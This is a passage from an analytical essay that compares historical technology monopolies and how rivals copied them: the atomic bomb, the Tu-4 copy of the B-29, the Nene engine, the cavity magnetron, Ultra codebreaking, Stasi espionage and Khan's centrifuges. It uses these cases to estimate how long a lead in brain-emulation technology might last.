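Britain acquired much of the same knowledge legitimately. Its physicists were ahead of the Americans on theory in 1941, and a British team worked at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from further atomic information. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, more than three years after the first Soviet test.

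British designers had helped make the American bomb, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for why Britain got its own bomb later than the Soviet Union. The British project had less money and a lower priority than the Soviet one. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and could take labour and equipment from a starving population and from occupied countries. The British case suggests that a rival's willingness to spend may matter more than how much it knows.

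In a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong list the first tests of the five original nuclear powers:

| Country | First test | Years after the United States | Access to the American project |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | Extensive espionage |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | Formal participation until 1946 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | No comparable access |
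| China | 1964 | 19 | No comparable access |

The two countries with the best access were also the fastest to build a bomb. But France and China started their weapons programmes later, and China was far poorer, so the dates reflect when each government wanted a bomb as well as how quickly it could make one. The dates are therefore weak evidence of how long an equally determined rival would have taken without inside help.

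### Keeping the secret from Germany

The evidence mostly supports Shulman's view that Soviet spying succeeded through sympathy with Communism, which Germany could not draw on. Ord notes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money and found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it large amounts of industrial information. Germany was much less likely to recruit the project's leading scientists, many of whom had fled Hitler and were helping to build a bomb because they feared he would get one first.

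The MAUD report reached Washington and Moscow, but apparently never Berlin. When interned German physicists heard about Hiroshima on the BBC, Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of them, at first refused to believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb. These facts do not show that American security could have withstood determined German spying. Germany's atomic spying appears to have achieved little, though little evidence about it survives. Germany had decided against a large bomb programme of its own, so it had less reason to look for one elsewhere.

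The historian Vince Houghton describes how American intelligence established in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton credits this to Groves's central control of the effort and finds that the later effort against the Soviet Union was not similarly centralised. President Truman abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not exist until two years later, and it had no agents in the Soviet Union during the monopoly.

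### How wrong the American forecasts were

Gordin collected predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The errors below compare them with the actual test in August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted wait or date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | About 2 years too late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | Two and a half years | More than a year too early |
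| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | At least 2 years too late |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |

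The CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date. It was wrong about that too, less than a year before the test.

People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves, unlike most other forecasters, knew about the uranium trust, and he believed that he controlled nearly all of a rare metal. Once people had a reason to look for uranium, they found that it was fairly common. Groves also knew more than anyone about the espionage, yet Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account. Groves was right that industry would be the Soviet Union's main difficulty, but he underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome it.

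Many forecasts were also vague about what they were predicting, since "having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning an arsenal. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. An emulation project could easily make similar mistakes about its rivals, especially if it overestimated the value of the secrets it had kept.

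The United States discovered the Soviet test only because an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Gordin argues that the Soviet government had not planned to announce it. Fuchs confessed the following January, so the Americans learned they had lost the monopoly before they had a full account of their worst leak.

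### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. Declassified government figures give 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Each bomb weighed nearly five tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry it. The air force had a few dozen of these planes, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

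Military planners therefore usually assumed that, even with the bomb, a European war would be long and would depend heavily on conventional forces, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues. A later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, reported by Holloway, supports their caution. It concluded that even the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. By 1957 a much larger arsenal, which included hydrogen bombs, could have turned the country into a radioactive desert.

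Politics also limited what the United States could do, because the country was demobilising and the public was tired of war. Stalin did not expect an American attack and decided that the best response to the bomb was to show that it did not frighten him. Some American officials, including James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb for diplomatic pressure. Historians still disagree about how far the administration threatened the Soviet Union with it and whether it changed Soviet behaviour.

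In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernstein points out that the plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors early and trust the Americans to share information later. If the Americans had backed out between those stages, the plan would have prolonged their monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the United States did not try to impose it by force.

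Truman was also reluctant to use the weapon again. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, he told the cabinet after Nagasaki that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the western part of the city, he refused to endorse planning for atomic attacks. It is hard to know how much of this restraint was moral, since he also had practical reasons for it. The United States had only 50 bombs and a Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, so victory would not have been easy.

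### How the comparison changes for emulation

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) discusses how human-level software, including emulations, differs from the history of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong add that bombs need rare materials and large equipment that is easy to identify, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Emulation falls between the two because only its scanning plant resembles a bomb factory.

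The theft of a finished emulation file and the software to run it would shorten the monopoly considerably. Kurchatov had a bomb design but still needed mines, reactors and a plutonium plant. A thief who owned a large enough data centre could stop other work there and run the emulation on existing machines. If the file needed little adaptation, the copying delay might be only weeks or months.

Hardware could also lengthen the monopoly, if the first project's government kept enough chips away from its rivals. Groves tried something similar with uranium and failed because prospectors could find more. A rival cut off from chips would instead have to build a chip factory, with a long chain of specialised suppliers, or make do with older machines it already owned. A partial blockade might leave it able to run a few emulations but not an economically useful number.

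The atomic dates are a better guide to how soon a rival could make its own emulations. Building a scanning plant would delay the rival much as building reactors delayed the Soviet Union. Based on the Soviet and British cases, four to seven years would be a reasonable estimate for a rival that began a crash programme after the first success. That estimate would be too long if the rival already had most of a scanning plant, and too short if the plant were harder to build than a plutonium industry.

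The Soviet Union used up its only atomic bomb in the 1949 test and needed more plutonium to make another. A thief could run as many copies of a stolen emulation as its computers allowed from the first day, which again shortens the time before the monopoly stops mattering. But the leader could copy its emulations just as easily. Using them as thousands of extra researchers and security staff, it might improve its technology faster than rivals could copy it, or find ways to stop them. That could lengthen the monopoly, provided the leader acted before the theft.

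The size of an emulation file makes it harder to steal than the atomic secrets were. One Soviet estimate put the atomic spies' total haul at 10,000 typewritten pages, or about 30 megabytes of text. An 8-petabyte emulation is more than 200 million times larger, and nobody could memorise it or hand it over in an envelope. The file's size does little to protect the method of emulation, however.

A thief could probably check a stolen emulation faster than the Soviets could check stolen material about the bomb. Beria's scientists could not be sure that their bomb worked until they exploded it, and when one of them showed Beria a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. A thief could start an emulation, give it tests that only a skilled person could pass, and quickly learn whether it had a working mind. Hidden sabotage would be harder to find.

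An emulation project might also keep its success secret, which the United States could not do after Hiroshima. Rivals would then lack the proof that persuaded Stalin to pay for a crash programme, and the monopoly could last longer. But the project would be more tempted to reveal its success than the United States was with the bomb, because emulations can earn money in almost any business, which would also attract companies as well as states as rivals. The American monopoly lasted four years against one serious challenger, the Soviet Union, which had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. An emulation monopoly could face several challengers that were richer than the Soviet Union had been and already close behind, and any one of them could end it.

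## Other wartime secrets: bombers, jet engines, radar and codebreaking

The United States never used an atomic bomb in war after August 1945, so no rival had a chance to recover one from a crashed plane. Most military technology is useful only near the enemy, who may then capture it. Four other secrets of the 1940s show how much this affects how long a monopoly lasts: the American B-29 bomber, the British Nene jet engine, the cavity magnetron (a radar part), and Britain's ability to read German ciphers. Rival powers got hold of all four within a few years, but what they could do with them varied widely.

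### The B-29 bomber and its Soviet copy

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the programme's cost at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project's. The crew sat in pressurised compartments and fired the guns by remote control, with analog computers to help them aim. The Soviet Union had nothing like it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, it had perhaps 32 serviceable four-engine bombers in 1945, all of an outdated type. The Americans had refused all three Soviet requests for heavy bombers under Lend-Lease, the American wartime supply programme.

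On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 bomber nicknamed Ramp Tramp developed faults during a raid on Manchuria and landed near Vladivostok. Two more landed in Soviet territory that year and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan, so it interned the crews and later let them leave secretly through Iran. It kept the aircraft, and the United States did not press hard for their return because it wanted good relations with the Soviets.

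Soviet pilots first had to learn to fly the B-29. A naval test pilot, Semyon Reidel, studied it with an English dictionary and the manuals he found on board, and his team relabelled every switch. On 22 June 1945 the government ordered an exact copy, later named the Tu-4. Stalin gave the job to the designer Andrei Tupolev and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already working on. Tupolev thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy and that his own design could beat it on range and payload. Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others, and the delays would add up.

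Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, left a second intact for reference and kept flying the third. The bomber had about 105,000 parts, and the engineers measured, photographed and numbered each one and analysed its material. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and Tupolev divided the manufacturing among more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations.

The aluminium skin shows why an exact copy was impossible. Its standard thickness was a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres, which Soviet mills could not produce because they rolled metric sheet. Rounding up everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made parts of it too weak. The engineers worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a thicker or thinner sheet to match, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The finished Tu-4 was only about 1% heavier than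 the B-29. The two magazines disagree about whether the draftsmen also converted every drawing to metric units, but the engineers had to redo the strength calculations either way.

Materials caused similar trouble. Soviet factories had little experience with many of the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants in the B-29, and had to learn how to make them. They could not make the large tyres in time, so Soviet agents bought some abroad as war surplus. The engines were a Soviet design developed from earlier American engines that the Soviet Union had made under licence. To Tupolev's amazement, his engineers managed to copy the remote-controlled gun system, which Western observers had thought was beyond them.

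The copiers also reproduced useless details, including a repair patch on the fuselage. Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked closely with Tupolev, told Smithsonian magazine that they did this because the secret police might have treated any visible difference as disobedience. Kerber, who wrote an admiring biography of Tupolev, is the main source for much of the story. However, CBS News reports that the museum's 12-year investigation also drew on newly declassified documents.

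The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after the order. That August, three flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers took them for the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version of the same design. The bomber became properly operational in 1948 and 1949, and by 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270. Copying the B-29 took about two years to a first flight and about four to a useful force, counting from the order, which itself came 11 months after the first landing.

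Boeing had not taken much longer to develop the original B-29. The American army ordered prototypes in 1940, the first one flew in September 1942, and B-29s went into combat in June 1944. Having three complete B-29s saved the Soviet Union a lot of research but did not help it build factories any faster. Soviet industry was less advanced and had just been through a terrible war, so it would probably have needed longer than Boeing to develop an original bomber of the same quality, though Tupolev might have disagreed.

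The Tu-4 still fell short of what Stalin most wanted, because it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. Early examples also suffered from overheating engines and runaway propellers. The design was a copy of a 1944 aircraft, and by the time the Soviet air force had large numbers of Tu-4s, jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. Those fighters were Soviet MiG-15s, which were themselves powered by copied engines.

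### The Nene engine, a leak by lawful sale

The Nene was the most powerful jet engine in the world when Rolls-Royce first ran it in October 1944. Britain lost control of it by selling it. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy Nenes and a smaller Rolls-Royce engine, the Derwent, and the right to manufacture both. The British government classified the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. It also delayed exporting the engines for several months on security grounds.

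The British government then gave way and let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes the government as short of money, in need of Soviet timber and warned that refusing would damage relations. Rolls-Royce was confident it could stay several steps ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, feared that Soviet copies could appear in as little as three to five years, and at one meeting he burst out, "How mad we are!" According to Hansard (1948), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Rolls-Royce received permission to sell ten Nene engines in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. With 30 Derwents, the total was 55 engines.

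George Strauss, the minister of supply, repeatedly pointed out that the engines were not on the secret list when Britain sold them (e.g. Hansard, 1951). A later minister explained that taking an engine off the list allowed its maker to publish its performance. The drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret, but a buyer could work out some of those from the engine, so a sale could still reveal secrets.

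The Soviet Union seems to have decided to copy the engines before they arrived. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) dates the secret decision to 15 February 1947 and adds that Soviet intelligence had obtained some of the engines' documentation. This is a hobbyist's history, and it repeats a story that nobody in Britain discovered the copying until 1958, which is wrong by at least seven years. An early plan to copy the engines is still believable, because the Soviet delegation that toured British factories in December 1946 included an engine designer, Vladimir Klimov, and a metallurgist. Seventeen Soviet engineers also trained at the Rolls-Royce works in Derby in 1947, officially to learn maintenance, so the buyers had some access to tacit knowledge.

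The turbine blades were hard to copy. They spin in gas at about 850°C, and at that temperature most metals slowly stretch under load. Rolls-Royce used a nickel-chromium alloy, Nimonic 80, that resists this stretching. Soviet metallurgists found a substitute that could stand the heat but stretched too much. In the Derwent copy, about 30% of the blades failed inspection, and engines rarely lasted the 100 hours their makers had promised. The factory initially needed 20,000 hours of labour to build one engine, but by March 1949 it needed only about 4,700.

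This partly supports George Wigg, a Labour MP who defended the sale in a debate recorded in Hansard (1953). Wigg said engineers had told him the real secret was the "know-how", which nobody could get from the engine alone. But Soviet factories developed their own know-how quite quickly. About 18 months after the first delivery, copied Nenes were powering MiG-15s, and Soviet squadrons had the fighter by October 1949. Klimov then enlarged the engine, raising its thrust by about a fifth, and in 1951 the head of the American air force told a secret Senate hearing that it was better than any American jet engine.

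Duncan Sandys, minister of supply in the next government, estimated in another exchange in Hansard (1953) that the sale had cut Britain's lead by about two years. His deputy, Austin Low, said in the debate with Wigg that a lead of about five years in 1946 had shrunk to three years or less by 1949. Both were Conservatives attacking a Labour decision, and neither explained how anyone had measured the lead. Labour members replied that government experts had expected the Soviet Union to learn nothing from the engines. If the experts did expect this, they were wrong. According to Hansard (1951), the Air Ministry had examined captured MiG-15 engine parts by November 1951 and found copies of the Nene.

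It took Britain that long to be sure because few MiGs fell where its side could reach them. An air minister noted in Hansard (1951) that most of the fighting took place over enemy-held territory. Soviet pilots also had orders to avoid areas where they might be captured. The orders were meant to keep Soviet involvement secret, but they also made the engine harder to capture.

The British government was more careful with the next engine, the Avon, which pushed air straight through from front to back. This "axial-flow" layout is more efficient than the Nene's, and Soviet bombers lacked it, according to Engel (2000), in *We are not concerned who the buyer is*. Britain wanted to export an airliner, the Comet, with Avon engines. A cabinet committee proposed that British technicians should do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for an engine's first 18 months, and that any spare engine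 kept abroad should stay in a building that the British owned and supervised. Officials considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the key to the embassy. The American government still objected, because it did not trust airlines to put security before profit.

Nobody found out whether the safeguards would have worked. Crashes grounded the Comet in 1954, and on May Day that year new Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial-flow engines that looked more powerful than the Avon. Soviet engineers had developed them without a British or American example to copy. An emulation company could use similar rules for machines on customers' premises, with its own guards and technicians, but the rules would not protect it against a rival that was close to succeeding independently.

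### The cavity magnetron

Radar works by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. Longer wavelengths need a larger antenna to form a narrow beam, and most radar at the start of the war used wavelengths too long for such an antenna to fit inside an aircraft. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved this problem by building a cavity magnetron, a copper block with several hollow chambers. Electrons swept past the openings and set up powerful microwaves inside, much as a stream of air makes a whistle sound. The waves were about ten centimetres long, so a small antenna could pick out a submarine on the surface or the outline of a town.

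Hans Hollmann, a German engineer, had already patented a magnetron with several cavities in the 1930s, but German radar makers had not pursued it. Britain's advantage was a version that produced enough power to be useful, and the knowledge that it was worth developing.

Britain gave away the magnetron almost at once. In September 1940 a mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took one to the United States, which was still neutral, because Britain needed American laboratories and factories to develop and produce it. The Americans had British scientists to explain the device and an electronics industry with time and money to spare, and they were soon building their own microwave radars. This ended Britain's monopoly but gave it far more radar than it could have made alone.

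For almost three years Germany learned nothing useful about the magnetron, even though Britain's navy was using it on ships and its air force was using it in night fighters that defended Britain. Fighters that were lost normally came down in the sea or on British soil.

H2S, a radar that displayed the ground below on a screen, would let bomber crews find their targets at night and through cloud, but some of the bombers carrying it were certain to crash in enemy territory. Its magnetron was a solid lump of copper, and British engineers could not find an explosive charge that would reliably destroy it. Some scientists wanted to use a less powerful tube that the Germans already knew about. The government decided that better bombing was worth the risk. H2S bombers first went into action on the night of 30 January 1943. Three nights later, one of them crashed near Rotterdam and the Germans recovered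 its magnetron.

The German company Telefunken examined the wreckage and received orders to build six replicas. The first practical result was Naxos, a receiver that detected the magnetron's signals, which German forces introduced in September 1943, seven months after the crash. It warned submarines that an aircraft was searching for them and let night fighters home in on bombers that had their H2S switched on. German magnetron radars took much longer. Telefunken made only a handful of one ground-mapping set, the Berlin A. A night-fighter radar, the Berlin N1, arrived in April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 saw service before Germany surrendered.

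Germany had a working magnetron for more than two years and never caught up. One reason is that a complete radar also needs receivers, switches and test instruments for the same short wavelengths. Germany had neglected that whole field and had to build it up while Allied bombers were attacking its factories and its armed forces were competing for the same few engineers. A receiver that only detected Allied radar was much easier to build, since its designers mainly needed to know which wavelength to listen for.

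The Allies also kept improving their radar. By November 1943 their bombers were beginning to carry three-centimetre radars, which the early Naxos sets could not detect, while German engineers were still learning to copy the older design. With another five years of peace and steady funding, the Germans would probably have succeeded, as Soviet engineers did with the Nene. Germany learned the secret from the crash too late in the war for it to matter much.

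Someone who stole an emulation would need computers but would have to build little else. The Naxos case is more worrying for the first project, because a rival that could not yet afford to run many copies could still study one, learn what deceived or upset it, and use this against the other copies.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma, the main German cipher machine, in about 1932, and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park extended the work to other versions of Enigma and to other machines. From 1941 the British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley during the war, yet the public heard almost nothing about the codebreaking until a former intelligence officer published a book in 1974.

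Ultra was more fragile than the secret of a bomber or an engine, because Germany could have ended it without capturing anything, by changing its ciphers as soon as it seriously suspected that someone was reading them. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. It did this as a precaution, without knowing about Bletchley, but the codebreakers could hardly read the submarines' messages for the next ten months.

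The British therefore had to be careful about how they used what they learned. If Ultra revealed the position of a supply convoy, commanders often sent a reconnaissance plane over it before attacking, so that the Germans would blame the plane. Only a few officers were allowed to know the source. Early in the war, the intelligence service presented the material as reports from an invented spy, code-named Boniface. As a result, some officers took it less seriously than they would have taken a German general's own words. The British also had to pass up some opportunities because they could not think of another way they might have found out about them.

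These precautions worked against Germany, where officers investigated the security of Enigma several times and kept concluding that it was safe. But the precautions failed against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, the civil servant who had sent Moscow the British report on the atomic bomb, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and gave his Soviet contacts raw decrypts of Tunny, a cipher that the German army used for its most important messages. The decrypts may have helped the Soviet army prepare for the Battle of Kursk in July 1943.

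Copying caused very little delay with Cairncross's material, because Soviet officers could use a decrypt about German plans as soon as someone translated it. But the decrypts did not give the Soviet Union Bletchley's machines or its trained staff, so the supply depended on Cairncross and would stop when he left. Similarly, someone who gave a rival the designs and research that a project's emulations produced would do serious harm, even without stealing the emulation files.

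The 9,000 staff kept the secret from the newspapers for thirty years, but Moscow was reading some of the results within months because one person with access to them was disloyal. Most of the staff knew only their own small part of the work. They supported the war, had signed a promise of silence, and had nothing to gain by talking to a reporter. Keeping the secret from the Soviet Union, however, required every person with access to valuable material to be loyal.

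A rival that learns a secret also has a good reason to protect it. If Moscow had revealed what it knew, it would have lost its source and possibly alerted Germany. It kept quiet, so the secret looked intact from outside. This is a reason to be cautious about Shulman's claim that armed forces have kept many secrets for a long time. Rivals may have known some of those secrets even though the public did not. An emulation project that has seen no sign of a leak could already have lost its secrets to a rival, as Bletchley had in 1943.

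### Whether use exposed the secret

| Technology | How the rival got it | Copying delay | What the rival still lacked | Did use expose it to capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 | Bombers landed in Soviet territory, 1944 | 23 months from order to first flight, about 4 years to a useful force | Range to attack America and return | Yes |
| Nene | Lawful sale, 1946–47 | About 18 months | At first, an alloy that did not stretch | No, the sale did |
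| Magnetron | Bomber crashed near Rotterdam, 1943 | 7 months to a detector, 26 to a night-fighter radar | The rest of the microwave industry, and time | Yes, once it flew over enemy territory |
| Codebreaking | An insider, 1942–43 | Almost none for the decrypts | The machines and staff to make its own | No, but careless use could have revealed it |

The magnetron is the clearest example of how a device's secrecy depends on where it is taken. It was safe for nearly three years in one kind of use but was lost in three nights in another. Emulations that run only in a guarded data centre are like the codebreaking machines at Bletchley, which stayed under British control even though their results travelled widely. If the owner sells the emulations' work remotely, as Shulman suggested, customers receive a finished design or a conversation, with no emulation for a rival to salvage.

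The owner might still reveal that it has emulations, because a small company that suddenly produces as much engineering work as a large one will attract attention, and so will its orders for chips and electricity. It could hide some of this by selling through other firms, as the British hid Ultra behind Boniface, but every disguise would limit what it could sell. The owner would have less reason for restraint than Bletchley had, though, because Germany could have made Ultra useless by changing its ciphers. A rival that finds out about emulations cannot stop them from working and can only try harder to steal them or build its own.

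Some uses will require emulations to run outside a data centre. A submarine cannot rely on a fast connection to shore, and an enemy can jam the link to a drone, so a military that owned emulations would eventually want to put them on board. At first the hardware would be far too bulky to carry. As the software shrinks and the hardware improves, the owner will face the choice the British government faced over H2S, and in a war it may well make the same decision.

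A captured computer would be easier to protect than the copper block of a radar magnetron. Its owner could encrypt the emulation and keep the key only in memory that is erased when the power fails. But if that protection failed even once, the captor would have a complete emulation, without having to match alloys or convert measurements from inches, and perhaps some working hardware from the wreck.

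## Industrial espionage and designs that were slow to copy

Much valuable technical knowledge belongs to companies operating in peacetime. Their engineers change jobs, their suppliers also work for competitors, and their customers can take their products apart. A commercial emulation project would be more like these companies than like Los Alamos or Bletchley, at least until a government took it over.

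### How soon rivals learn, and how long they take to copy

The American economist Edwin Mansfield made the first systematic attempt to measure how fast companies' secrets leak. In a survey of 100 American firms, published in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* in 1985, he found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, the details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

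These figures fit Hanson's claim to Yudkowsky that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. They also suggest that rivals would know roughly what a ten-year emulation project was doing for most of that time. But Mansfield measured how soon rivals learned something, while Hanson's lead of about a year was the time before a rival could compete, which also depends on how long it takes to turn the information into a product.

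In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied how much time and money it took to copy a new product. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the original firms supplied estimates for the other 14. They measured copying time from the start of the imitator's own research until its version went on sale. On average, copying took 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the original had taken.

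For about half of the products, copying took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the original development time. The table applies these ratios to projects of different lengths.

| Time the original took | Copying time at 40% | At 70%, the average | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 15 years | 6 years | 10.5 years | 15 years |

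An emulation project would probably take a long time, so a rival starting from nothing on the day of the first success could need most of a decade. Hanson's estimate of one year is only plausible if rivals have already done most of the work, as he assumed.

Copying cost at least as much as inventing for about one product in seven, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often the original firm had better know-how from long experience with related products, and its patents did not reveal that know-how. Patents did little to prevent copying. They raised its cost by a median of 11%, and rivals had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

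All of this imitation was legal and involved products meant for sale, which a rival could usually buy and study. If an emulation never left its owner's data centre, a law-abiding rival would have less to work with than Mansfield's imitators did, but a thief might have much more.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a later stage in the spread of knowledge, when other organisations cite a piece of work. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays may be so much longer than the ones in Mansfield's survey because a citation usually means that someone has found a use for the work.

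### What East Germany gained from its spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much a whole economy gained from theft. The evidence comes from a database in which the Stasi, the East German security service, logged everything its informants in the West sent home. The database survived the regime's collapse by luck. For 1968 to 1989 it lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of the pieces to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the matched pieces concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

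For each sector, the study compared West and East German total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. It tested whether the gap narrowed more over three years in sectors that had recently received more stolen information relative to their size. The calculation allowed for each side's patents and the initial size of the gap.

Without East Germany's industrial espionage, its productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been an estimated 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15% and puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

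The Stasi chose where to spy, so it could have favoured industries that were about to improve anyway. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes two checks for this. One uses only the information that could be predicted from informants already active in 1970, since later priorities could not have influenced where those people worked. The other looks at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. The stolen information also had no clear effect on productivity in 18 other countries, which supports the finding because East Germany was not sharing the information with them.

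The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in 1989 was 189% higher than East German productivity, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. By those figures, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been only about 2% lower without espionage, compared with 13.3% lower in the published article. Both versions also rely on reconstructed East German statistics and use patents as a stand-in for research spending.

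Most of what the Stasi collected was probably useless to industry. Its evaluators graded about 40% of the items and rated 2.8% of those as very valuable, but those few account for most of the measured benefit. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer in their careers. An emulation project would learn little from counting its leaks, because one report with the right information could matter more than thousands of others.

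Espionage helped East Germany most in the sectors where it was already closest to matching the West. Glitz and Meyersson think its engineers were better able to use the information in those sectors. By the same reasoning, stolen scanning protocols would help a rival with a half-built scanning plant much more than a rival without one.

The stolen information partly replaced East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure for this reason, and because science needs an openness that secret services cannot allow. One of her examples is the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the head of the Carl Zeiss company in Jena formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples, and informants delivered both in 1988. Zeiss showed its first chips to the East German leadership that September, when Japanese firms had already been mass-producing such chips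 for about two years. East Germany never managed to produce them in large numbers.

### Uranium centrifuges in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, carried out one of the most successful industrial thefts on record. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas about a thousand times a second so the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them, and each must be almost perfectly balanced or it will break apart.

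India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan offered his services to the Pakistani government a few months later. That autumn he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs for several machines and a list of the companies that supplied their parts.

The supplier list may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could not make the special steel, high-frequency power supplies and vacuum equipment that centrifuges need, so Khan's buyers ordered them from European firms. Many of the parts also had ordinary uses, and export controls were weak. Pakistan enriched its first small quantity of uranium in 1978, and by most accounts it could make enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s. According to Khan, China also supplied a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. Pakistan did not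 test nuclear weapons until 1998, but political caution explains much of the delay after the mid-1980s.

Pakistan needed two to three years to get a few stolen machines working and roughly a decade to get a militarily useful plant. Dutch centrifuge research had begun in the 1950s, so Khan skipped about twenty years of it.

His later customers did worse with the same technology. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from his network in 1987, but did not enrich uranium in a sizeable group of connected machines until 2006. Libya began buying in the 1990s and received complete centrifuges, large quantities of parts and documents for a bomb. It had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

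Politics explains some of the difference, since Iran suspended work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure and Pakistan felt more threatened than Libya did. But Pakistan also had nuclear engineers with experience and a programme director who had worked at the original laboratory, while Libya had the machines but hardly anyone who knew how to use them.

### Stealth fighters and jet engines

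In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that Libya's problem has become normal, even for great powers, because weapons have grown more complex. This complexity has raised the industrial and scientific capability, which economists call absorptive capacity, that a country needs before it can use someone else's design. It has also made more of the necessary knowledge tacit. For example, a designer with thirty years of experience may recognise that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why.

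This section compares two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. German naval yards were less experienced and had ignored reports about the design since 1903, but they matched it within three to five years, partly because civilian skills carried over. Krupp's steelmaking, for example, was as useful for armour as for other products.

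In the late 1990s China began work on the J-20, a stealth fighter meant to rival the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. China had far more money than imperial Germany, access to foreign companies and a huge hacking campaign, but Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior after twenty years. They also point to Japan's F-2 fighter, which was developed from the American F-16 with American help. The F-2 cost at least twice as much as the F-16 and was no better.

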